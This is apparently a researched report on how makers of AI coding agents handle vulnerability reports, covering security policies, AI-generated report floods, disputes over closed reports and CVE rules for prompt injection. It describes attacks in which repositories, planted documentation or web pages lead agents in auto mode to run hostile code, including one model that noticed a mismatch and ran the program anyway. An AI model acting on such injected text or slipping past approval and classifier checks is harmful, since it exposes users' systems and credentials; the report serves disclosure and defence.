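Forks, separate copies of a project that other people develop, often inherit a policy that no longer fits. DevEco Code, an OpenCode fork on the code-hosting site GitCode, kept OpenCode's text unchanged. A reporter who follows it will look for a GitHub form and then write to OpenCode's makers about a product they do not maintain. The *Security Policy* of jiulingyun/openclaw-cn, a Chinese fork of OpenClaw, has a translated section on deployment but still uses an earlier product name, Clawdbot, and lists the original author's email address. The kai-code repository contains OpenChamber's *Security Policy*, including OpenChamber's name and contact.

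A wrong address can send details of an unpatched flaw to someone who has no duty to act on them. A copied threat model can also be wrong. ugoenyioha/opencode's *Security* shows a fork handling this properly. After adding an optional sandbox, its developer rewrote the section that had said there was none. Any fork that adds a sandbox also needs to change OpenCode's rule that sandbox escapes are out of scope, or it will promise isolation while rejecting reports that the isolation failed.

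### Why exclusions need reasons

Older open-source projects have had more time to decide which vulnerability reports to reject. curl, a tool and library for transferring data over networks, has one of the most detailed lists of exclusions. The *Security Policy* in its repository only points to the full document, which lists 19 kinds of problem that curl generally does not treat as vulnerabilities and explains each one.

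For example, curl's policy classifies a fault that keeps the processor busy for a long time but eventually ends as a bug, not a vulnerability. Legitimate transfers can also use all of the processor's time, so applications must already cope with that. The policy also excludes attacks that require tricking someone into running a particular curl command, because an attacker who can do that could have the victim run something far worse.

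When a policy explains why it excludes something, readers can apply the rule to cases the policy doesn't list and see where the rule stops. curl says it excludes small memory leaks because long-running programs already have to manage growing memory use. By that reasoning, a large leak or one that exposes sensitive data might qualify, and curl accepts both possibilities. Readers couldn't infer those exceptions from a policy that said only "memory leaks are out of scope."

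Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, uses a threat model to decide what does not count as a vulnerability. The model treats the operating system and the developer's own code as trusted, but not data that arrives over the network. Node.js's *Security* counts a memory leak as a vulnerability only if, among other conditions, an untrusted party can trigger it without a mistake by the application's developer, and the attack uses far fewer of the attacker's resources than the victim's. The project evaluates every report it receives on HackerOne against this model.

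Django, a framework for building websites in Python, treats reports as invalid if they depend on a developer's failure to clean up user input, and its policy includes a short program as an example. The ticket that led to clearer wording, *Emphasise user responsibility within "Reporting security issues" to detail invalid reports*, describes a reporter who argued that a flaw must be real because "even ChatGPT" had written code with the same mistake. The ticket proposed an explicit rule in the hope that it would improve reports, or at least shorten the replies to bad ones.

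Homebrew, a package manager used mainly on macOS, assumes that each machine has one user. It protects its own code, package information and release systems against attackers who do not already control that user's account, command line, configuration or chosen third-party sources. Most of its policy's exclusions follow from this limit on which attackers it considers.

Agent projects can borrow the method more safely than the rules. curl and Homebrew can assume that whoever controls the command line is the user. A coding agent may run a command because of text in a stranger's issue, so a policy that made the same assumption would exclude most of the attacks that matter. OpenCode similarly excludes malicious configuration files on the grounds that users control their own configuration. That is true of a file the user wrote, but not of one that came with a repository they just downloaded. Because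 OpenCode states its reason, a researcher can at least point out where it doesn't hold.

### When a scanner reads the policy

In May 2026, the developer Andrew Nesbitt ran a couple of AI-assisted scanners over curl's code. The day before, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had described a real vulnerability that Anthropic's model Mythos found there. Nesbitt's scanners read curl's disclosure policy, which then listed 16 exclusions, and applied it to their own results. They marked one class of findings as real bugs worth fixing but not security issues under the project's rules.

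In one case, a scanner found that curl could crash on an extreme configuration file, and built such a file to prove it. Because a user would have to run curl with an attacker's configuration, which the policy excludes, the scanner filed the finding as an ordinary quality problem. Nesbitt saw less noise than in comparable runs on projects without a written policy. He thinks the policy's stated reasons explain much of the reduction, since a tool can match a finding against a specific explanation more easily than against a general statement.

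The account is plausible, but it is one person's experience with one codebase. Nesbitt does not give the number of findings or the share that the scanners demoted, and he did not run the scanners on curl with the policy removed. People have also audited curl for years, and its exclusions are exceptionally detailed, so the findings may be better and the policy may have more effect than elsewhere. The account doesn't establish whether the scanners wrongly demoted any findings, which would be the most serious error.

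In June 2026 Astral, which makes tools for the Python language, added a threat model to one of its GitHub components. According to the change note for Astral's *Security policy* (2026), it is meant to give security scanners a baseline for what is in and out of scope. GitHub security researcher Peter Stöckli told Help Net Security, in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), that his team's auditing agents first list a project's components, entry points and user actions, and record what each is for. A function that runs commands may be an intended feature of a library, and it is a vulnerability only if that effect is unintended. Because a coding agent's purpose is to run commands, a scanner without this information would produce mostly false alarms.

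Nesbitt recommends that each exclusion name the pattern, state flatly that it does not qualify, and give enough explanation for readers to apply it to similar cases. He also recommends supporting the list with a threat model of three or four paragraphs. He would add a rule that a mismatch between the documentation and the software's behaviour, which scanners often report, is a vulnerability only if people relied on a protection promised in the documentation. This distinction is central for agents, because a sentence about when the agent asks for approval may be either a description or a promise.

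Policies can be hard to find. Nesbitt collected around 500 repositories with some kind of threat model file, and the files had many different names and were sometimes several folders deep. A standard machine-readable format has fields for what is in and out of scope, but he has not seen a scanner that uses it.

Letting a scanner follow a policy from the repository it is examining is risky, because a dishonest or careless project could write exclusions that hide serious flaws. A safer design keeps the findings the policy excludes in a separate list, as the scanners did for Nesbitt, so that a person can check them.

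### How AI-written reports changed the rules

Volunteers have done much of the extra work created by automated reporting. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). He suggested that each report might take a maintainer two to eight hours, so a batch of 100 could take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty weeks of full-time work.

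According to GitHub, private vulnerability reports also rose across its platform, from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. Requests to GitHub for CVE identifiers reached almost 4,000 in May, nearly ten times the number a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Vulnerability reports are arriving faster than GitHub can review them* (2026) adds that some advisories were taking several weeks to appear, which delays warnings to users.

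Not all of these reports are junk. GitHub assigned an identifier to between 91% and 94% of requests throughout the increase. But most of those requests had already got past a maintainer, so the rate is a poor measure of the quality of the reports that maintainers see first. According to Nesbitt, ISC found that 89% of the reports it received through one platform were false positives. Even accurate reports can be a burden when many people run the same tools. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called the project's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicates, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

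The mildest response from projects is to demand better evidence. OpenClaw gives low priority to reports without reproduction steps, demonstrated impact and advice on a fix, and explains on its trust page that asking for a fix filters out scanner output. Asking for a fix also disadvantages researchers who can prove that a boundary failed but don't know the codebase well enough to repair it. As AI models get better at writing patches, the requirement will probably filter out fewer automated reports.

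GitHub's private reporting form limits each person to 25 reports in 24 hours across all repositories and five to any one repository. By default, a repository accepts ten reports a day in total, though maintainers can change that number and exempt reporters they trust. This shared limit protects volunteers' time, but a burst of worthless reports could exhaust the limit and force a researcher who has found a serious flaw to wait until the next day. A project that keeps the limit should therefore offer a second private channel.

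Django requires reporters to say which AI tools they used and for what, and to verify that the vulnerability is real. According to the text Willison (2025) quoted, its team closes apparently unverified AI output without a reply and may ban people who keep sending it. curl asks people to write briefly and "in your own human voice", but neither project objects to using AI to find flaws.

OpenCode goes furthest, rejecting all AI-generated reports and automatically banning anyone who submits one. The maintainers say they receive too many to review. A copy of the policy in agentluffy/opencodetest's *Security* includes the threat model but not the ban, which suggests that the maintainers added the ban later.

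General bans on AI are still uncommon. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies on AI contributions, most of them from very popular GitHub projects. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. Only 31.3% had any rule about AI in issues, bug reports and security reports, and those rules tended to be more restrictive. Many projects therefore have a policy on AI-written code but not on AI-written vulnerability reports.

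A ban on AI-generated text is also hard to apply to security reports. Michael Catanzaro, who tracked these reports for the GNOME desktop project, found that reports made without AI had become "moderately unusual" and that reporters rarely disclosed using it. Some GNOME projects forbid AI-generated text in their issues. Because most vulnerability reports would break that rule, Catanzaro decided to stop forwarding reports to those projects' trackers and only tell the maintainers that a report existed (Help Net Security, *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window*, 2026). He asked maintainers to make an exception for vulnerabilities.

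For reports from 1 August 2026 onwards, GNOME also cut its period of secrecy from 90 days to 30, whether or not AI was involved. Catanzaro thought the shorter period would suit GNOME even without the extra reports, because maintainers tend to either fix a flaw within weeks or leave it until the deadline. The Linux kernel project immediately discloses reports that appear to be AI-generated, reasoning that attackers can probably find the same flaws with the same tools. curl now asks people to report low- and medium-severity flaws directly in its public tracker and handles only serious ones privately.

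Bug bounty programs have also changed what they pay. curl stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne, then returned to the platform a month later without rewards. It now refuses reports by email because its team loses track of them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in widely used open-source software, paused new submissions. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google cut the base reward for a memory flaw in Chrome to $500 and now prefers a short report with a working demonstration to a long explanation. For Android, it raised the top reward to $1.5 million and shifted its focus to flaws that are harder to detect with AI tools.

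Lower rewards remove one motive for sending worthless reports, but they can also drive away skilled people. Shubham Shah, a security researcher who has reported flaws for a decade, told Help Net Security that he could not see himself continuing with programmes that treat him like someone with no track record. GitHub's exemption for trusted reporters partly addresses this complaint, since it lets maintainers reward a good track record without paying for it.

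For most agent projects, a rule about evidence is easier to apply than one about authorship. A maintainer can check whether a demonstration crosses a documented boundary, but often can't tell who or what wrote the description. GitHub's form now has an optional box for reporters to declare that they used AI. If a project automatically bans AI use, reporters who tick the box risk exclusion, while those who used AI but leave it blank may still have their reports considered.

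## Are reports rightly closed as intended behaviour?

Makers of coding agents are most justified in closing a report when only a model's judgement failed, and least justified when ordinary software ran a repository's code before anyone had agreed to it. In the disputes of 2026, makers argued that the user chose to open the repository, that the user approved the action, or that the documentation warned of the risk. Each defence is sometimes sound, but makers have also used it where it did not apply.

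### The user chose to open the repository

Cursor's command-line agent can work in a worktree, a separate copy of the project that keeps the agent away from the files the developer is editing. Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security found that while Cursor prepared this copy, it ran a command from the repository. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, the command ran before Cursor asked the developer whether she trusted the repository. It also ran outside the sandbox, even if she had switched the sandbox on.

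Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July 2026. On 23 July Cursor released a build that waits for the trust prompt before running the command. On 29 July it closed the report as "informative", a label for reports without security impact. Cursor reasoned that an attacker needs the user to clone or open a malicious repository, and that Manifold had not demonstrated a way around workspace trust. Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what the product is for. It also pointed to a 2025 flaw in Cursor that had the same precondition and still received a CVE identifier and a severity score of 8.8.

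Cursor's point about workspace trust is weak, because code that runs before the trust prompt doesn't need to bypass it. Cursor fixed this by showing the prompt first. A company can improve a product without conceding a vulnerability, but here Cursor changed the behaviour that it then classified as harmless.

The sandbox failure makes the closure even harder to defend, and Manifold said in August that Cursor had not fixed that part. In *Run Modes*, a documentation page last updated in autumn 2026, Cursor promises to "ask for your approval" when a command runs outside the sandbox. A developer who has switched on a sandbox would hardly expect that promise to exclude commands the product runs for its own purposes, though Cursor could answer that it covers only commands the agent requests. Cursor has also treated its sandbox as a boundary before. According to The Hacker News (2026), it published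 an advisory in February 2026 for a sandbox escape that Novee had reported.

Cursor relied on the same defence in its dispute with Mindgard. The firm had found that Cursor's editor on Windows ran a program from the repository as soon as someone opened the folder. The attack needed no model or injected text. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* says that the bounty programme closed the firm's report on 16 January 2026 as informative and out of scope, then reopened it the same day after HackerOne reproduced the flaw. In July, Cursor still maintained that the finding was out of scope, because customers decide which repositories to bring in.

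Cursor announced in August that its editor no longer looks for this program in the opened folder. Its staff confirmed in the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* that the change was separate from Workspace Trust. The editor evidently works without the old behaviour, so it is hard to see what purpose it served. Cursor was entitled to refuse a bounty for the finding, but refusing one did not make the behaviour intended.

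Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* argues that customers can share responsibility only for decisions the product shows them. Developers open unfamiliar repositories every day to review pull requests or investigate bugs, and they expect to inspect the contents without running them. Cursor recommends Workspace Trust for such work, but its *Agent Security* acknowledges that the control is off by default and that restricted mode "breaks AI features". It advises, "For untrusted repos, use a basic text editor instead." A developer who follows this advice cannot use Cursor's agent on unfamiliar code.

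Other makers reached different conclusions about the same kind of flaw. The security firm Cymulate reported it in four products, and The Hacker News described the results as they stood in early June 2026:

| Product | What the maker did with Cymulate's report |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Paid a bounty, then lowered the severity to low |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Accepted the finding as valid but released no patch |
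| OpenAI's Codex desktop app | Closed it as not applicable, because an attacker who can replace the program already has access to the system |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Closed it as informative, because findings that require a malicious program "lack an attack vector" |

OpenAI's reasoning would be right about an attacker who was already on the machine, but Cymulate's attacker only had to publish a repository and wait for someone to open it. In Copilot CLI, the program ran before the folder-trust prompt appeared, so the user had not yet agreed to trust the folder.

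Closing a report as intended behaviour is justified if the product asks the user first, explains what trusting the repository permits and leaves her a practical alternative. Even a well-timed question can be too vague. Datadog Security Labs found that after a user trusted a repository in Codex or Claude Code, the repository's code could run before she sent her first prompt, and neither agent asked her to approve a command. A user who thinks she is only letting the agent read a folder has not knowingly agreed to run its code.

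### The user approved the action

In *GhostApproval*, the security firm Wiz reports a flaw that makes this defence fail in six coding assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. In each, a malicious repository could lead the agent to files outside the project. The approval prompt could show a harmless file name while the agent edited a different file.

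According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, Amazon, Google and Cursor treated GhostApproval as a vulnerability and fixed it. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged Wiz's report but had released no fix when Wiz published its findings in July 2026. Anthropic rejected the finding for Claude Code as "outside our threat model", arguing that users are responsible for a change once they have trusted the folder and accepted the edit.

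Anthropic's argument fails if the prompt named the wrong file, but Anthropic had another answer. Forkast reports that Claude Code gained a warning about such redirected files in version 2.1.32, on 5 February 2026, and Anthropic told Wiz that this was before it received the report. If the warning appears before the edit and names the file that will really change, a user who continues has made an informed choice. Anthropic could then rightly close a report about that version, and for a better reason than the one it gave first. clinesec's *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain* calls the original position coherent but criticises Anthropic for assigning responsibility to the user before mentioning that it had already added a warning.

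Consent can also come too late. Hyrax (2026) describes a confirmation dialog that appeared after the agent had written the file, so a user who refused could only undo the change. If the file controls who can log in to the machine, an attacker may get in before the user undoes it. Such a prompt can help a user reverse a mistake, but it does not authorise the write.

When an agent runs in an automatic mode, its maker can argue that the user approved its actions in advance. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review for the AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy. In both modes, a classifier approves commands that it judges safe. Milanov and Khlaaf added a harmful program to a copy of an open-source library, along with documentation that presented the program as part of the project's security checks. They then asked each agent to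 test the library's security, and both agents ran the program without asking for approval.

The AI Now Institute designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. The researchers report repeated successes but no success rate. They stopped once the program had run, and The Hacker News (2026) points out that no sandbox restricted it.

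AI Now concluded that the attack fell outside both companies' disclosure policies, but informed them anyway and offered to help them reproduce it. Neither company formally rejected the finding, and neither had commented when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* appeared.

AI Now may have been too quick to rule out reporting to OpenAI, whose safety bounty does not require a broken security limit. AI Now would have had to give a success rate, and its argument that no change to the model can remove the weakness might have counted against the report. But a recommendation to require a sandbox for unfamiliar code would have given OpenAI an action to take.

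In July, users had to switch on either mode, so the makers could argue that users had accepted the classifier's decisions. That argument weakened for Claude Code on 14 August 2026, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans. Users who had never set a default received a notice in the product, which gave them a chance to object, but ignoring a notice is not the same choice as turning the mode on.

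Anthropic's evidence also weakens the defence in manual mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, which replaced the text of one of each tester's prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers caught it, and only about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts did. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Even so, given these figures, Anthropic cannot treat a click as good evidence that the user considered the risk.

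A maker can still reasonably close a report when the user approved an accurate description of the action before it happened. The user had the information and the power to refuse, and no software can guarantee that people will use these well. But the approval mainly shows who was responsible for the decision, and is poor evidence that the product protected the user.

### The documentation warned of the risk

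Jonathan Santilli's report about OpenCode tests this defence without any prompt injection. He found that version 1.1.25 read a configuration file from any repository he opened and, without asking, started the local MCP servers listed in it. The repository's author could list any program, including a harmful one. In *The repository that runs code*, Santilli writes that the maintainers answered, "This is not covered by our threat model." They pointed him to their policy's warnings about the lack of a sandbox and about external MCP servers.

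Santilli respected the maintainers' openness but thought their threat model differed from what users expect. Developers tend to regard cloning a repository as safe and configuration files as data. A maintainer may open a repository a stranger attached to a bug report, and a job applicant may open one an employer supplied as a test. Neither is likely to read OpenCode's security policy first. Santilli published his account because the maintainers did not intend to change the behaviour.

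The maintainers applied their policy consistently, but the policy assumes that users write their own configuration, which was not true here. OpenCode could keep the feature and ask users before using it. Anthropic documents a separate approval prompt for MCP servers listed in a project's file, though some Claude Code sessions skip it. The missing prompt was therefore a design choice that the maintainers could have reversed, unlike a model's tendency to obey planted text.

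Johann Rehberger's report about Claude Code is a better case for the maker. In August 2026 he asked the agent, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to summarise a web page. The website led it through steps that each looked reasonable and ended with it running his code. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he tried three variants five times each, with success rates of 60% to 80%. Four successes in five are consistent with a true rate between 38% and 96%, and Rehberger did not present the results as comprehensive.

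Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed and closed the report as informative. Rehberger paraphrased the company's explanation as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". He agrees that the real boundary should be operating-system isolation and limits on network access. If Anthropic promised only a best effort, a successful attack does not show that it broke its promise.

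A warning justifies closing a report only if it describes the risk that materialised. Anthropic warns in its security documentation that "no system is completely immune to all attacks", but that is broad enough to cover any flaw. Cursor's warning about its automatic mode is more specific. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to the company's documentation, recorded on 23 June that Cursor now described its allowlists and classifier as best-effort guardrails. Cursor had made the classifier-based mode its recommended default on 29 May.

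That warning would justify closing a report that a command had got past the classifier, but not Manifold's report a month later, because neither the allowlist nor the classifier was involved in the worktree flaw. A maker can fairly rely on a warning that users could read before they took the risk, but not on one it wrote in response to the report.

### What products advertise and what they exclude

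The makers' warnings often concern the same features that they recommend for safety. The quotations below come from the makers' documentation and public announcements.

| Feature | What the maker advertises | What the maker disclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | It "matched or outperformed manual review" | It "does not eliminate risk" |
| Cursor's Auto-review | "The safest useful setup for most people" | "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary" |
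| Cursor's allowlist | "deterministic behavior with a small set of trusted repeat actions" | "best-effort, not a security boundary" |
| Cursor's sandbox | A command inside it "cannot freely read protected files" | Findings that depend on malicious input "generally fall outside the scope" of the bounty |

These statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a classifier can outperform a tired user and still miss attacks. But someone choosing a mode sees the recommendation, while the disclaimer may be on another page. A July 2026 copy of Cursor's *Run Modes* had a section headed "Auto-review is not a security boundary". The autumn version still warns that the classifier can make mistakes but no longer has that heading.

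The allowlist's description is harder to reconcile with its disclaimer. Cursor recommends the feature to people who want deterministic behaviour, which suggests that nothing outside the list will run without approval. But Cursor warns in its enterprise documentation that "determined agents or prompt injection might bypass it". Cursor could therefore quote the warning to close a report of such a bypass, even though the researcher could reasonably quote the recommendation in support of it.

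Anthropic supports its advertising with far more evidence, but some of it shows little about auto mode itself. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which left very little for auto mode's classifier to improve.

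The 720 failures are also compatible with Rehberger's successes, because Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, while Rehberger developed his for the product he was attacking. Willison (2026) contrasted Rehberger's result with Anthropic's "bold claims" for auto mode. Anthropic's own warning that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security is the more accurate criticism.

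Makers also advertise an activity that their defences treat as risky. AI Now's attack began with a request to review third-party code for security problems, a use that both Anthropic and OpenAI promote. AI Now concludes that agents able to run commands should not handle untrusted data at all. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that this goes too far. He said the danger comes from giving one process untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect it. Separating these would let people use agents for security work. But a maker that advertises this work and leaves the separation to customers has weak grounds for blaming them when they use the agent as advertised.

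### Should an advertised protection count as a security boundary?

One argument for treating the classifier as a boundary is that users rely on it. If Anthropic persuades developers to stop reviewing commands by telling them a classifier does it better, the classifier replaces the approval prompt, which some makers treat as a boundary. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability also covers violations of an implicit security policy, and advertising is reasonable evidence of that policy.

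Excluding advertised protections also gives makers a bad incentive. A company could advertise a safety feature to attract customers, disclaim it in the documentation and then close every report about it. Researchers would have less reason to look for failures in the protection most users depend on.

The argument against treating a classifier's misses as vulnerabilities is that every classifier has an error rate. Anthropic reports that auto mode missed 7% of the attacks in one test. If each miss were a vulnerability, every version would have countless vulnerabilities, and the company might respond by publishing fewer figures. Calling the classifier a boundary could also harm users, who might rely on it instead of setting up the sandbox that Rehberger recommends.

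Whether a report is rightly closed also depends on what the maker claimed. The claim that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" compares averages, so one successful attack cannot disprove it. A researcher would have to show that auto mode lets through more harmful actions than typical users do. But if the maker claims that a sandboxed command cannot reach certain files, a single repeatable counterexample disproves the claim.

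Some statements about classifiers describe something closer to a fixed limit. Anthropic says auto mode's classifier is "designed to never approve" certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside party, and that a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command herself. This tells users that the action is unavailable in auto mode, so a researcher who repeatedly got the classifier to approve it would have good grounds to report a broken boundary, although Anthropic could argue that "designed to" describes an aim. Rehberger's demonstration ran code without stealing data, so it did not test this limit.

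The most reasonable rule is therefore to treat specific, unconditional promises as boundaries, even when they appear in a product announcement, and to treat comparative claims as something to measure. By this standard, Cursor should have accepted Manifold's finding about the sandbox. Anthropic could decline to call Rehberger's attack a vulnerability but would still have reason to investigate it.

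Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shows that such an investigation can be worthwhile. Apollo gave Anthropic attacks that had succeeded against auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. The classifier was then tested on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic can evidently use examples of failure to improve auto mode, so "working as designed" is not a sufficient reason to leave an outsider's example unexamined.

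## Who tells users about a flaw once it is confirmed?

The maker of a coding agent usually decides whether users hear about a flaw, because it writes the advisory and often assigns the CVE identifier. The CVE Program recommends an identifier whenever users need to act, but it leaves makers considerable discretion, which they have used inconsistently. Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid a researcher for showing that a stranger's text could make their agents leak credentials, but none published an advisory. Months later, similar findings led to a CVE identifier for Anthropic's agent and an advisory with the highest possible severity score for Google's.

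Public notice matters most to people who pin their software, which means keeping it at one version so that it cannot change without their knowledge. Pinning protects them from a bad update, but it also keeps them on a flawed version until someone tells them to switch.

### Who can assign a CVE identifier

More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can assign CVE identifiers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). They include software makers, open-source foundations, research firms, bug bounty companies and national response teams. Each can assign identifiers only to flaws within its approved scope, such as those in its own products. Organisations called Roots oversee groups of CNAs, and ENISA has been a Root since November 2025. A few CNAs of last resort handle flaws that no other CNA covers. A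 researcher who is not a CNA has to ask one for an identifier.

Under the CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, a maker's refusal to assign a CVE ID is harder to get around before a flaw is public than after. The CNA with the most suitable scope still gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is public, the CNA has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or stays silent, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign an ID within a further 72 hours. If the flaw is private, a researcher who disagrees with the maker's finding that no vulnerability exists has to go through a dispute process.

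Every CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must give researchers a way to request a CVE identifier without accepting terms that restrict its assignment or publication. If a maker that is a CNA takes requests only through a bounty programme with a strict confidentiality clause, it gives up its right of first refusal to assign the identifier, and the researcher can go to another CNA.

The rules recommend that a CNA disclose a flaw and give it an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the maker needs to act or assess their own risk. This applies even if no fix exists. A CNA that cannot decide after a reasonable effort should assign an identifier anyway, so that people have a name for the problem. Because these are recommendations, a maker that ignores one has not necessarily broken the rules.

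### Prompt injection and hosted services

The CVE Program's rules have no provision on prompt injection, but they forbid a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, such as AI or cloud services. A maker that is a CNA therefore cannot refuse an identifier just because the flaw involves a model. It has to determine whether someone can exploit a weakness in the product to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems.

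Under another rule, a way to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. This supports makers in some of the disputes described in the previous section. For example, Anthropic would not have to assign an identifier to every attack that its auto-mode classifier misclassifies. But a harness fault that let a command run without reaching the classifier would count, because it is a flaw in the implementation.

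More specific guidance has been slow to appear. By October 2025, a working group on AI had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should receive identifiers. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* dates the group to August 2024. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the draft covered prompt injection, and the group found most problems in the applications built on models rather than in the models themselves. The Board, which governs the programme, was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

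NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for the same view on the grounds that an identifier is useful if it helps people find and repair a particular product. Every language model is open to hostile prompts, so assigning an identifier to one model's susceptibility would not help its users act. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application that passes unchecked text to a database that is working as designed. It makes one possible exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify the affected file and stop using it.

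The argument is convincing for a flaw in a harness, which has versions and can be patched. It is weaker when a provider releases a model that resists injection much better than the last one. Switching to the newer model is then practical advice, even though that model is not immune, and users of the old model may never get that advice.

CNAs do assign CVE numbers to some prompt injections. The catalogue of software weaknesses has a class for them, and by mid-November 2026 the database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 CVE records in that class. The true number is probably higher, since CNAs can instead classify an injection by the harm it caused, such as command execution.

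One record in the class closely fits the boundary test. In Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a crafted prompt could bypass the human consent that the product requires before it runs code. The record includes an instruction for users to upgrade to version 0.8.5 and is reproduced in GCVE, another public database. Another record covers a chat assistant that reveals its hidden instructions to logged-in users, which is far less serious than leaking a repository's credentials. Whether an injection gets a CVE number evidently depends partly on who requests one and which CNA they ask.

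Flaws in hosted agents are less likely to get CVE identifiers. OpenAI (2025) says in its CVE assignment policy that it will assign identifiers to exploitable and important flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. It also excludes jailbreaks, misconfigurations and fixes that only add an extra layer of defence. The same flaw could therefore get an identifier in the version of Codex that developers install but not in the version that runs in OpenAI's cloud.

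OpenAI can reconcile this with the CVE Program's rule on technology types, because customers have nothing to install when it repairs a server. But if an attacker could have read a customer's secrets before the repair, the customer needs to replace them and check what the agent changed. The rules count the need for action by someone other than the maker as a reason to disclose. OpenAI's word "generally" allows for such cases.

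### How CVSS scores a flaw that works only sometimes

CVSS has no field for a success rate. Version 3.1, which many records still use, has an attack complexity field that can only be low or high. It is high when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A GCVE record lists high attack complexity for a GitLab flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue.

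The choice can change a flaw's severity level. In version 3.1 the base score is an impact figure plus an exploitability figure, rounded up to one decimal place. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the exploitability figure is

8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

In the invented case, the attacker works over the network (0.85), needs no special privileges (0.85) and depends on the developer giving the issue to her agent (0.62). If control of the build file exposes secrets and lets the attacker alter releases, the impact figure is 5.18. Rating attack complexity as low (0.77) then gives an exploitability of 2.84 and a score of 8.1, which is "high". Rating it as high (0.44) reduces exploitability to 1.62 and the score to 6.8, which is "medium".

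Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether to rate the complexity high or low. The stranger's paragraph worked in only 9 of 20 runs, and he could not control how the model sampled its output, which suggests a high rating. But he could file the same issue in hundreds of repositories with almost no effort, which suggests a low one. Under either rating, an attack that works 5% of the time gets the same score as one that works 45% of the time.

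Version 4.0 handles this slightly better because it has a separate field for attack requirements, which can cover an attack that may need several attempts against the same target. But that field also has only two values, so an advisory about an injection should give the measured success rate next to the score, along with the model and settings that produced it. CISA adds a different kind of assessment, called SSVC, to some records. It covers whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack and how much control the attack gives. Automation matters here because an unreliable attack is much more dangerous if a program can repeat it.

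### What AI companies gained in 2026

AI companies have gained a role in assigning CVE identifiers, as reported in August 2026, but the role concerns flaws that their models find in other people's software. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then head of CISA's vulnerability response branch, described the plan at the Black Hat conference. According to Nextgov/FCW, selected AI companies would be able to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities they discover with their own models.

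The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets participants assign CVE identifiers and publish records under narrow conditions. The pilot lasts six months, followed by a review. A participant must have people validate its findings, and it may not assign an identifier to a flaw in a product whose maker is already a CNA. If the maker is not a CNA, the participant must offer the maker a choice of CNAs. If no other CNA has assigned an identifier and published the record after 72 hours, the participant can do so itself. For medium- and high-severity flaws, it must also follow a documented process for coordinated disclosure.

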